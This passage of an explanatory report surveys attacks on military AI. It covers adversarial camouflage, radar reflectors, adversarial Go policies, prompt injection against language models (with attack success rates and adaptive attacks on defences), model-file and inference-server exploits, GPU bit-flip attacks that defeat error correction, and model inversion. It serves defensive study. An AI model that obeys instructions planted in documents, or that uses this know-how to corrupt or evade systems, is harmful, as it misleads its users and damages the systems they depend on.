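The comparison uses the same colours and number of points, so the arrangement must have caused the fall. But replacing the colours with another camouflage palette largely removed the effect. The researchers did not test real fabric, and faded dye or mud might similarly weaken the pattern.

*VFACamou* (2026) tested a printed shirt and trousers designed to fool cameras on drones. In simulation, the patterns hid people between 14% and 96% of the time, depending on which detector the pattern was designed for and which one it was tested on. Outdoors, a drone filmed one person wearing the clothes, and the paper shows the results only as a chart. The success rate counts every frame in which the detector missed the wearer, including any it would have missed if the person had worn ordinary clothes.

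An object hidden from a camera may still be detected by another sensor. *When appearance and motion disagree* (Reifschneider, 2026) studies the defence of a port against explosive drone boats. In simulation, patches on the hull hid the boat from the camera in up to 29% of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the model. No patch made the detector label a hostile boat as harmless in any of 420 configurations. A boat hidden only from the camera still appears on radar, so a simple rule can raise the alarm whenever radar tracks something that the camera does not report.

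An ordinary disguise gets past that rule. Houthi forces have attacked ships in the Red Sea with fishing boats, and some of their boats carried dummies to make them look crewed. The camera correctly identifies a fishing boat, and the radar also detects an object there. Reifschneider therefore compares the type of boat with how it moves. In simulated direct attacks at 15–20 knots, checking how fast a supposed pleasure boat was approaching the port caught 94–95% of attacks, while checking speed alone caught 12%.

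The attacker can respond by slowing down. From six nautical miles away, a boat that stays below the limit on closing speed takes at least 31 minutes to arrive, compared with 18 minutes at 20 knots. A boat that passes by and turns towards the port late may leave the defenders only about a minute. Together the two checks also flagged 12.3% of harmless pleasure boats. If 200 such boats approached on a summer day, the port would have about 25 false alarms, and on most days there would be no real attack. All of these tests were digital and used recorded ship positions instead of radar data.

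### Reflectors in radar images

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes pictures by combining radar echoes collected along a flight path, and works at night and through cloud. An enemy can add bright spots to these pictures with corner reflectors, metal plates joined at right angles that send a radar signal back towards its source.

*SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025) used a computer simulation to choose the positions and angles of reflectors on and around military vehicles. The attacker did not know the radar's viewing direction. Four reflectors placed this way, each 30 centimetres across, fooled a classifier in 69.1% of the images it had previously recognised correctly. Randomly positioned and tilted reflectors fooled it in only 7.4%, even though they were kept facing four different directions. When the simulation was used to choose the placement, the rate was 40.7% with three reflectors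 and 82.2% with eight.

Most of the reflectors' effect came from computing their positions, unlike the effect of the aerial patches. The same positions also fooled a second classifier, AlexNet, 76.9% of the time, although other models were fooled less often. Human analysts may be less likely to notice this attack than one on photographs, because SAR images are hard for people to interpret and a few extra bright spots may not look strange.

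But Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a SAR system. Soldiers would have to position and tilt each reflector on uneven ground to match the simulation, and the vehicle would have to stay in place for the reflectors on the ground to keep working.

### Marines in a box and bombers under tyres

Two informal cases are better known than any of these experiments. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and former US Army Ranger, describes the first in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. In a DARPA project, engineers spent six days training a detector on Marines walking around. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the detector unnoticed, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

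The story comes from a DARPA official's recollection, and no images or scores were published. It is better evidence of distribution shift than of mathematical attacks, because the Marines computed nothing and moved in ways that were missing from the training data. It also shows how easily people can find such gaps when nobody has told them how to behave.

In the second case, satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. Observers first guessed that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the tyres as an example of how to confuse computer vision and said that many models have difficulty recognising an aircraft covered in them. Her remark supports the claim that tyres can confuse some recognisers, but she gave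 no error rates, and nobody has shown that the tyres made a weapon miss.

### Opponents trained to exploit an agent

An agent trained by reinforcement learning also takes its opponent's moves as input, so the opponent can choose part of what it receives. The clearest demonstration of adversarial policies, the purpose-built opponents mentioned earlier, comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human. They kept KataGo fixed and had their own agent play against it repeatedly, rewarding the agent for winning. The agent eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

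The attacking agent was not a strong Go player in general. It lured KataGo into building a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. Playing millions of training games against itself had made KataGo superhuman without exposing this weakness, because neither side in those games tended to play that way.

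In 2024 Tseng and other members of the team tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first added hand-made examples of the attack to KataGo's training, the second trained KataGo against a succession of new attackers, and the third used a different type of neural network. Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations of that attack.

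There seems to be no public test of this kind against an agent flying a real fighter. The Go result applies only partly to such an agent. Anyone can download KataGo and practise against it without limit, but an enemy would need a copy of Centaur to do the same. Physics also limits an aircraft's manoeuvres, and a pilot who tries an unusual one against a real opponent may be killed. Still, the result weakens any argument that decades of simulated experience make an agent safe from surprises, because KataGo had vast experience too.

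### Instructions hidden in data

Language models are vulnerable to a related attack called prompt injection. A model receives its user's instructions and the documents it is working on as one long sequence of text. The model is trained to follow instructions, but nothing in the sequence reliably distinguishes the user's instructions from sentences in a document that look like instructions. If an analyst asks a model to summarise captured papers, and one of them contains an instruction to leave out a certain name, the summary may omit that name.

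Database software once had a similar problem, which programmers solved by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equivalent separation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may therefore never be completely preventable.

Measured success rates depend heavily on how often the attacker can try. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that strong attacks from a test by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time with ten attempts and 63.0% of the time with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 would almost always succeed, so the model must resist some attacks consistently. Later models may do better, but an enemy that can leave thousands of documents for the other side to collect has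 many attempts, although it may never learn which worked.

Testing a defence against a fixed list of attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

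It is safer to limit what the model can do after reading untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system that plans its actions from the user's request alone, so documents can supply facts but cannot change the plan. It completed 77% of the test tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. The design would stop a document from making the tool send a file to a stranger, but a false sentence in the document could still end up in a summary.

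### What defences for recognisers cost

The usual defence for image recognisers is adversarial training, in which developers attack the model while they train it. For each image, they search for the change δ, no larger than ε per pixel, that raises the loss the most, and then adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image:

choose θ to minimise the average of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

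The search may need several extra passes through the network for every image, so training can take many times longer. Training this way can also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. In a standard experiment that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, the model sorted small photographs into ten classes, and the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8 of 256 shades.

| Training | Ordinary images | Attacked images |
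|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

With these figures, adversarial training improves overall accuracy only if the enemy alters more than about 16% of the images. This trade-off has since improved. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 94% accuracy on ordinary images and 74% on attacked ones, using far more computing power and artificial training images. Their model still misclassified about a quarter of the attacked images, in one of the most heavily studied tests in the field. Training against small changes to every pixel also gives little assurance against a large patch or a set of reflectors.

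Certified robustness replaces tests with a proof. For the linear model it takes one division. An image with a score of 3, in a model whose weights add up to 100, keeps its label as long as no pixel changes by more than 3 / 100 = 0.03. For deep networks, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of the image and take the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and that answer appears with probability *p*, no change smaller than

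R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all pixels and colours. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, R is about 0.58.

"Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing" (2019) guaranteed the right answer for 49% of images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, against changes smaller than 0.5. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three colour values by 1 each, for a total size of √3, or about 1.7, so the guarantee does not cover even this change. Other methods certify against patches directly. PatchCleanser, published in 2021, guaranteed the right answer for 62% of ImageNet images if a single square patch covered no more than 2% of the picture. A sheet on a car's roof covers much more than 2% of a picture cropped to the car.

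As a more practical precaution, Zhang and colleagues considered splitting the training data, building several models, and replacing the one in use if an enemy steals it. They found that this generally does more harm than good, because each model learns from less data and is weaker. They favour combining cameras, radar and intercepted signals, because an enemy then has to fool several sensors at once. The drone-boat study supports this for patches, but its disguised boats show that one cheap disguise can sometimes fool both sensors.

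### Decoys, jamming and netting are often cheaper

An enemy may have easier ways to attack a military AI than with adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because they require so much knowledge of the target and there are often cheaper and more effective alternatives. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) says that an attacker who already has access to the network will often find it easier to attack the AI's software or data than to compute adversarial examples. The National Academies also write that ordinary cyber threats frequently outweigh the new ones.

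Against cameras, the evidence favours ordinary camouflage over printed patches. Branches and netting hide a vehicle from people as well as software, and they don't stop working when the other side updates its model. A printed patch may be conspicuous to people, and once the other side has noticed it, they can often train the model to recognise it. Ordinary camouflage has limits too. In the close-up pictures in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), military vehicles with foliage, netting or multispectral covers generally remained visible. The covers mainly made it harder to tell one type from another, such as a Leopard 2 from a T-90. That may be enough to cause a wrong decision if both sides in a war use similar tanks.

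The objection is weaker where the cheap alternatives do not work. Jamming a drone's radio link cuts off a remote operator, but an onboard recogniser can keep working without it, which is a main reason for putting one on board. Corner reflectors are already cheap, and the simulations suggest that calculating their positions could make them about nine times as effective as placing them at random. Prompt injection takes the enemy little more effort than writing a document.

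An enemy can also combine decoys with adversarial examples. The calculation that lowers a detector's score for a real tank can instead raise its score for an empty field, so the enemy could look for a cheap pattern that the detector classifies as a tank and lay copies of it across the countryside. Each copy would use up one of the other side's missiles or some of an analyst's time. Zhang and colleagues left this kind of deception for later work, so their reassuring conclusion applies only to hiding.

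## Attacks on the software and hardware that run the model

A trained model is a file of numbers that a computer must load and run. An intruder who gets into that computer can change the model's answers, copy its parameters, read the data it processes or shut it down, without needing to fool it with an adversarial patch or poison its training data. The National Academies therefore define "AI corruption" to include manipulation of hardware and software as well as data.

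| Layer | Typical weakness | What an intruder gains |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Opening the file runs code hidden in it | Control of the computer, so false outputs or stolen data |
| Libraries | A tampered release of a trusted package | The same, on every machine that installs it |
| Inference server | Obeys messages from anyone on the network | Stolen weights and users' questions, or loss of service |
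| Memory and processor | Stored bits change | False outputs, crashes, sometimes control of the computer |
| Update channel | Accepts a false or outdated model | False outputs from a whole fleet |
| User accounts and logs | Too much access and no records | Stolen data, with no trace of who took it |

### Files, libraries and updates

Many developers save models with pickle, a Python tool that saves objects to a file and loads them back. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, which can include running another program. Someone who opens a model from an untrusted source may therefore start an attacker's program before the model is even used. An accuracy test won't reveal the attack if the model itself works normally.

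PyTorch has a safer loading mode that is supposed to accept only weights. In April 2025 its developers warned in an advisory, CVE-2025-32434, that a malicious file could run code even in that mode in versions before 2.6. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the weights and a description of how they are arranged. This keeps out hidden programs but not backdoors planted through the training data, because those backdoors are in the weights themselves.

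Intruders can also get in through software libraries. In December 2024 attackers put a cryptocurrency miner into several releases of the Ultralytics package, which many developers use to install the YOLO object detector. They tampered with the process that builds the package, so reading the public source code would not have revealed the miner. The miner only stole computing time, but the same access would have let the attackers copy a detector's weights or alter its answers.

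The update channel carries new models to equipment in the field. Carefully designed equipment accepts a file only if it has a valid digital signature, which proves who signed the file but not that its contents are sound. In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in a signed update of SolarWinds' network management software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. An enemy that cannot forge a signature might still resend an old model whose signature remains valid, perhaps one it has already learned to fool. The receiving computer can prevent this by rejecting any version older than the one installed.

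### Inference servers that copied the same flaw

An inference server is a program that keeps a model loaded and answers requests over a network. Large models run on several processors, so the parts of the server send each other messages. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes several widely used servers that used pickle to read these messages without checking who had sent them. Anyone who could reach the right network port could make the server run a program.

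| Server | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with a data-only format, October 2024 |
| vLLM | Made a redesigned engine the default, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Began checking that messages come from a holder of a secret key, May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes when Oligo published |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix when Oligo published |

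The flaw spread because programmers copied each other's code. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular reused code from both projects. An armed force that runs two different servers as a precaution may therefore have the same flaw in both.

According to Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks, an intruder could use the flaw to steal model data and secrets, move on to other internal systems or install a cryptocurrency miner. The company found thousands of internet connections open to the same messaging software, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. Much other software uses the same library, so this figure is not a count of vulnerable AI systems.

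The severity of the flaw is debatable. The Hacker News (2025) lists two scores for the Meta version, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. The usual scale rates the first as medium and the second as critical, so an administrator who repairs critical flaws first might fix it immediately or weeks later, depending on which score they read. A server on an isolated military network is harder to reach, but one infected laptop inside the network would be enough to attack it.

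### One flipped bit

An intruder who cannot change the model file may still be able to change the copy of it in memory. Many models store each weight in 16 bits: one for the sign *s*, five for the exponent *e* and ten for the fraction *f*. For ordinary values the weight is

(−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f / 1024)

A weight of 0.0625 is 2⁻⁴, so *e* is 11, or 01011 in binary, and *f* is 0. The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position.

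| Flipped bit | New weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.06256 |
| Seventh fraction bit from the bottom | 0.0664 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.03125 |
| Sign bit | −0.0625 |
| Highest exponent bit | 4,096 |

The highest exponent bit is worth 16, so changing it from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. That bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical network. A node that normally adds up contributions of a few hundredths may then receive one in the thousands, which outweighs all the others. The later layers pass the distortion on, so the network gives much the same answer for any image.

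Rowhammer is a way to flip bits in memory without permission to write to them. A memory chip holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row of cells many times a second. Reading one row repeatedly drains charge from neighbouring rows, which can flip a bit before the next refresh. Researchers have known for more than a decade that this works on the memory of ordinary processors. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They had to activate a single row at least 12,300 times within one refresh period to flip a bit, and they found eight flips in the four memory banks they tested.

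They then tried four of these flips on five image recognisers with 16-bit weights. Two of the flips changed the highest exponent bit and cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to less than 0.1%. One of these two cut the best model's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. The test has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would score 0.1%. The other two flips changed the fraction and lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

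These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model. Each attempt moved the model in memory so that the flip hit a different weight. With one of the harmful flips, eight attempts were enough to reduce the models' accuracy by over 99% on average, and all 50 took about half an hour.

The attack works only if the intruder can run programs on the same card as the model, as customers of some cloud services can, and the card's error correction is off. Tests on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and the RTX 3080, produced no flips, though a different pattern of reads might have produced some. With 32-bit weights, none of the known flips fell on the highest exponent bit. A server shared by several users is a more likely target than a computer inside a missile, which does not normally run outsiders' programs.

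A recogniser that scores 0.1% is also obviously broken, so the effect is more like a loss of service than a controlled deception. Defenders can detect even a subtle change to the weights by computing a checksum when they load the model, then recomputing it at intervals and comparing the two.

### What error-correcting memory does

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that let the card check its data. The A6000 appears to store one extra byte for every 16 bytes of data. The card can correct one flipped bit in such a block, and can detect two but not repair them. Three flips can look like a single flip somewhere else, so the card "corrects" the wrong bit and passes on false data. Lin and colleagues measured a 3–10% slowdown in machine learning with ECC on, and cite a loss of about 6.5% of the card's memory.

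In 2025 that was enough to stop the attack. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) concentrated more of the reads on the rows next to the target. With ECC off, it produced between about 72,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA cards, compared with 16 in the original attack.

A short calculation explains why this defeats ECC. If *f* flips land at random in a gigabyte made up of *N* blocks, the number of blocks hit twice is about

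f² / (2N)

where *N* is about 67 million. With 16 flips, the expected number is 0.000002, so ECC corrects practically everything. With 378,000 flips on the most vulnerable card, the A5000, it is about 1,060. The researchers tested a quarter of a gigabyte on that card, where the formula predicts about 265 double flips, and they found 306. They also found two triple flips. Because the number grows with the square of *f*, an attack that flips ten times as many bits causes a hundred times as many errors that ECC cannot correct.

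With ECC on, the A6000 suffered an uncorrectable error about once an hour. Each error stops the card until someone resets it, which can take up to 20 minutes on a cloud system. If every recovery took that long, the card would be out of service a quarter of the time. The researchers also used bit flips to gain full control of the computer with ECC on. Three attacks published after GPUHammer had achieved this only with ECC off. An intruder with full control can copy the weights or replace the model, not just break it.

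NVIDIA had recommended ECC as the main defence. It is still worth having because it corrects most bit flips or turns them into visible crashes. But *GPUThor* covers only one generation of workstation cards, and only the A6000 was tested with ECC on, so its rates do not necessarily apply to other hardware.

### What captured equipment gives away

An enemy who recovers a drone may be able to extract its model without breaking into a network, because the drone has to carry the model to run it. Engineers can encrypt the model file, but a weapon that must start by itself also has to carry the key, so encryption may only delay a well-equipped laboratory.

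The recovered weights let the enemy compute adversarial examples against the exact model. In RAND's experiment on attackers' knowledge, this worked only modestly better than attacking a substitute model, but unlimited practice may matter more. The enemy can try hundreds of camouflage patterns in a hangar and see how the model responds to each. With a copy of an agent that flies aircraft, the enemy could train its own agent against a fixed opponent, the method that defeated the Go program KataGo. The enemy can also install the model in its own weapons.

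Weights may also reveal something about the training data, for example which vehicles a force has managed to photograph. In model inversion, an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and searches for a picture that the model strongly assigns to a chosen class *c*:

choose z to maximise score_c( G(z) )

Here *G* is a second network that generates realistic images from a list of numbers *z*. The resulting image tends to show a typical member of the class and is not necessarily a training image.

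Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, tried to measure this leakage for military testers. Their software reconstructs pictures for each class and computes four percentages:

- Quality loss: how often an independent classifier assigns the pictures to the right class.
- Feature loss: how often a written description of a picture, produced by a vision-language model, points to the right class.
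- Label loss: how often such a model picks the right name for a class.
- Model stealing loss: how well a copy trained with the pictures classifies the original training images.

The overall score is the average of the four. The pipeline rates a score below 55% as low risk and one above 65% as high.

| Model and images | Feature loss | Label loss | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, everyday objects | 75.0% | 90.0% | 69.0% |
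| MobileNetV2, everyday objects | 58.5% | 80.1% | 64.3% |
| ResNet50, everyday objects | 51.0% | 69.8% | 55.9% |
| VGG16, military vehicles | 14.6% | 25.8% | 40.9% |
| VGG16, military vehicles, tuned tools | 27.7% | 33.2% | 46.0% |

The results on everyday images may overstate the strength of the attack. Those images came from ImageNet, as did the training data of the network that generated the pictures. That network could already generate those kinds of object, so part of the score may reflect its training rather than a leak from the model under test.

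The military scores are weaker still. The model sorted vehicles into five classes, so guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the classes were equally common. Quality loss was 100% in the first trial, but the procedure keeps only pictures that the target model already classifies correctly, and Shumaker and colleagues acknowledge that this measure does not capture what a picture really shows. The other three scores averaged 21% in that trial, hardly better than guessing. They averaged 29% in the second trial, in which the researchers represented the worst case by tuning their tools on the model's own training data, which a real attacker would not have.

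This is only mildly reassuring, because the target model was right on just 70% or so of its test images, and the team thinks this low accuracy helped reduce the leakage. A more accurate recogniser might reveal more. The rating also depends on the attacks that testers choose, so "low risk" means only that the attacks they tried recovered little.

### The Army's NGC2 memo

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is a US Army platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and uses AI to manage the data. In 2025, Anduril won a contract of about $100 million to build a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's Chief Information Office, signed a memo that called for treating the prototype as "very high risk". Breaking Defense first published the memo's findings in Pomerleau's *Army says it's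 mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

The memo says, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," and adds that the Army could not verify that the software was secure, as quoted by Mike Stone of Reuters (2025). According to Reuters, any authorised user could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that had not passed an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity vulnerabilities in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities still to assess.

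If every account has unlimited access, an enemy needs only one password to reach all the data. Suppose a network has 1,000 users and each has a 0.1% chance of losing their password to an enemy in a given year. The chance that at least one password is lost is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. If accounts are restricted, the enemy probably gets only the data available to that user, but in the prototype it would have got everything. Without logs, nobody could later establish what it had taken. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* reports that Chiulli warned of adversaries gaining lasting access that the Army could not detect.

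The Army and the companies replied that the memo was out of date. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said that staff had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks and that one application still needed work. Anduril said the memo described an earlier state of the system. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, the Army said that a planned exercise went ahead on 15 September without delay.

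These statements are consistent with the memo. The vulnerabilities it counted were in outside applications, so Palantir's software could have been sound even though the system around it was flawed. Restricting accounts and switching on logging within ten days is also plausible, but nobody can recreate the logs missing from before then. No independent test of the repairs appears to be public.

Congress also had doubts about the programme, and its final defence authorisation act for 2026 withholds half of the money until the Army explains its plans for buying, testing, integrating and fielding the system, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. Lawmakers also want the National Security Agency to give the system's encryption "high assurance" certification, according to The Washington Times (2025). The House's original bill contained a similar funding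 limit and, according to Bill Sponsor's *House Bill 3838* (2025), passed on 10 September, three weeks before the memo became public, so news of the memo cannot have prompted the limit. Certified encryption would not solve the problems in the memo, because it keeps outsiders from reading the traffic and the prototype gave too much access to people already inside the system.

The programme has since grown. The Army chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead the shared data layer, DefenseScoop (2026) reports. Officials told Axios (*How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026) that every application now goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before deployment, and that security teams keep scanning it in use. Soldiers tested more than 90 technologies at a single exercise that summer, so reviewers have many systems to check. Code scans look for flaws in programs and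 would not find a backdoor or a shortcut in a model's weights.

### How much of the risk is conventional

All of the memo's complaints would have been just as serious in a network that had no AI and carried only maps and messages. The Army has faced similar complaints before. Fortune (2016) reported that the Pentagon's operational testers had found continuing cyber security vulnerabilities in WIN-T, an earlier battlefield network, and warned of a risk to the wider defence network. The flaw in the inference servers was also a kind of mistake already known from older software.

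The National Academies call strong cyber defence the first line of defence against "many (probably most)" adversarial attacks. This is an expert judgement, and there is no public count of military incidents to check it against. It is convincing for the attacks described here, because almost all of them begin with a stolen account, an unpatched server or an untrusted file. The use of a learned model mostly affects what the intruder can do afterwards. For example, an intruder can use stolen weights to design camouflage, or make a slight change to the model that is hard to detect from its behaviour.

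An armed force that has not yet restricted its accounts, signed its model files and patched its servers would probably gain more from doing so than from adversarial training. Adversarial training may come first for a drone that flies without a radio link, because an enemy can reach its model only through its camera images or by recovering the wreck.

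## How flaws in learned models differ from ordinary software faults

An ordinary software fault is a flaw in code that people wrote to a stated specification. Armed forces dealt with such faults long before they used trained models, and one contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers in 1991. Investigators traced that fault to particular machine instructions, which makes it a good comparison with a trained model's mistake.

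### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The Patriot battery assigned to protect Dhahran's air base did not fire at it. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, attributes the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

When the radar detected a possible Scud, the software predicted where the missile would be at the next look. It then ignored everything outside the range gate, a small area around that point. The prediction required the time in seconds, but the clock counted whole tenths of a second, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011…), but the computer's registers held only 24 bits. According to Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), cutting the fraction short made it too small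 by 2⁻²⁰ of its value, about one part in a million.

error per tick: 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

ticks in 100 hours: 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000

total error: 3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

The Patriot battery had been running for about 100 hours, and its clock was off by about 0.34 seconds. GAO gives a Scud's speed as about 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), at which a missile covers about 575 metres in 0.34 seconds. GAO's table, however, puts the shift in the range gate at 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. This discrepancy does not affect the conclusion that the gate had shifted too far for the system to track a Scud. Israeli recordings showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours, and the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, after about 20 hours. At the same rate, the shift after 100 hours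 would have been 250%.

The rounding alone should have been harmless. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times are too small by one part in a million, a ten-second interval is wrong by only a hundred-thousandth of a second. Skeel traced the larger error to an incomplete update. While adapting the software for fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the time, but they inserted it in only some of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The software then subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, so the interval was wrong by the full 0.34 seconds.

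The Army's Patriot office received the Israeli recordings on 11 February and released corrected software on 16 February, nine days before the attack. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for long enough to lose a target. GAO says the software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) cites Army documents that put its arrival in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, so it may have been in the country for two days before it reached Dhahran. Until it arrived, crews could have set the clock back to zero by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the soldiers.

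### A missed tank, property by property

Suppose the vehicle detector misses a tank that is on grass and half hidden by trees, because it gives the tank a probability of 0.45 and the threshold is 0.5.

| Property | Patriot clock | Missed tank |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Ticks must convert correctly to seconds | Labelled images and a loss function |
| Location of the flaw | A few machine instructions | Spread across the parameters |
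| Reproducibility | One formula gives the error for any running time | The same image repeats the miss, but does not predict others |
| Test coverage | Shows which instructions the tests ran | One image runs nearly all the code |
| Effect of a fix | Limited to calculations that use the time | Can change the answer for any image |
| Discovery by an adversary | Requires the code, recordings or luck | Often a computer search on a substitute model |

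*Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) explains the difference in terms of how software is specified. Traditional software has a deductive specification, which states either the right output for each input or the rules the program must follow. Engineers verify the program by checking it against the specification, and validate the specification by checking whether it captures what the users need. A learned model's specification is inductive, because developers define the behaviour they want only indirectly, by choosing data and a training objective. Kroll and Berzins ask what engineers could verify such a model against.

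A contract can require a detector to find 95% of tanks on average, so a single missed tank does not violate it, whereas a clock that loses a third of a second is faulty however well other clocks perform. Engineers can also place firm limits around a model, such as blocking any strike inside a protected zone, but within those limits they still have no rule for which pixels make a tank.

Ordinary software can also lack a correct or explicit specification, so the contrast with learned models is not sharp. The Patriot's program had a specification, but it was based on a false assumption about how crews would use the system. Its designers expected it to defend against Soviet aircraft in Europe and to stay in one place for only a few hours. Kroll and Berzins also point out that older AI built from facts and hand-written rules has only an implicit specification, since its behaviour emerges from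 how the rules combine.

A clearer difference is that a flaw in a learned model is harder to locate. GAO's staff checked the machine instructions that caused the tracking error, and Skeel inferred most of the cause from two published clock errors. In the detector, no single multiplication is wrong. Its score for the tank is the sum of very many small contributions, and each parameter behind them also helps to classify other images. The Norwegian researchers who removed a backdoor from a traffic classifier traced it to particular connections, but their network had only about 10,500 weights.

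*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) contrasts AI failures, which depend on context, with mechanical failures, which are usually predictable and repeatable. Failures of learned models can be repeatable too. If the parameters, software and image file stay the same, the detector will normally miss the same tank every time. Ordinary programs can be less consistent, because some bugs depend on what happens to be in memory. But the Patriot's clock error follows a formula, so a measurement at eight hours can be used to predict the failure at 100 hours, whereas nobody can calculate from one missed tank which other tanks the detector will miss.

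Programmers measure test coverage as the share of a program's instructions or branches that the tests have run. High coverage is weak evidence of correctness even for ordinary code. A one-minute test could have run every instruction in the Patriot's clock conversion and found an error of only 0.00006 seconds. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, because each image passes through practically the same instructions and a single test can give nearly full coverage. Coverage must instead mean how well the tests represent the situations the system will meet, which are unlimited in number. The US Department of Defense's technology readiness ratings, which run from 1 to 9, have a similar gap. Browne and Bailey warn that a model could reach level 7, a prototype shown in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

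A toy detector with two features shows how a fix can spread. Shape measures how tank-like an object looks and sand how much of the background is sand, both from 0 to 1:

score = 4 × shape + 2 × sand − 3

A positive score means "military vehicle". The half-hidden tank has a shape value of 0.7 and no sand, so it scores −0.2 and the detector misses it. A tractor on sand, with a shape value of 0.2, also scores −0.2, so the detector correctly rejects it. The developers then run one training step on the tank image, using the earlier loss function and a step size of 0.5. This raises the weight on shape to about 4.19 and the constant to about −2.73.

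| Vehicle | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden tank on grass | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Tractor on sand | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The detector now finds the tank but calls the tractor a military vehicle, although the new training image contained neither a tractor nor sand. Developers can reduce such side effects by including old images when they retrain. Fixes to code can have side effects too, as the half-finished improvement to the Patriot's clock did, but the Patriot's programmers could have searched the program for every place that converts the time. Developers can't search a detector in the same way for what a change will affect, because it uses the changed parameters on every image.

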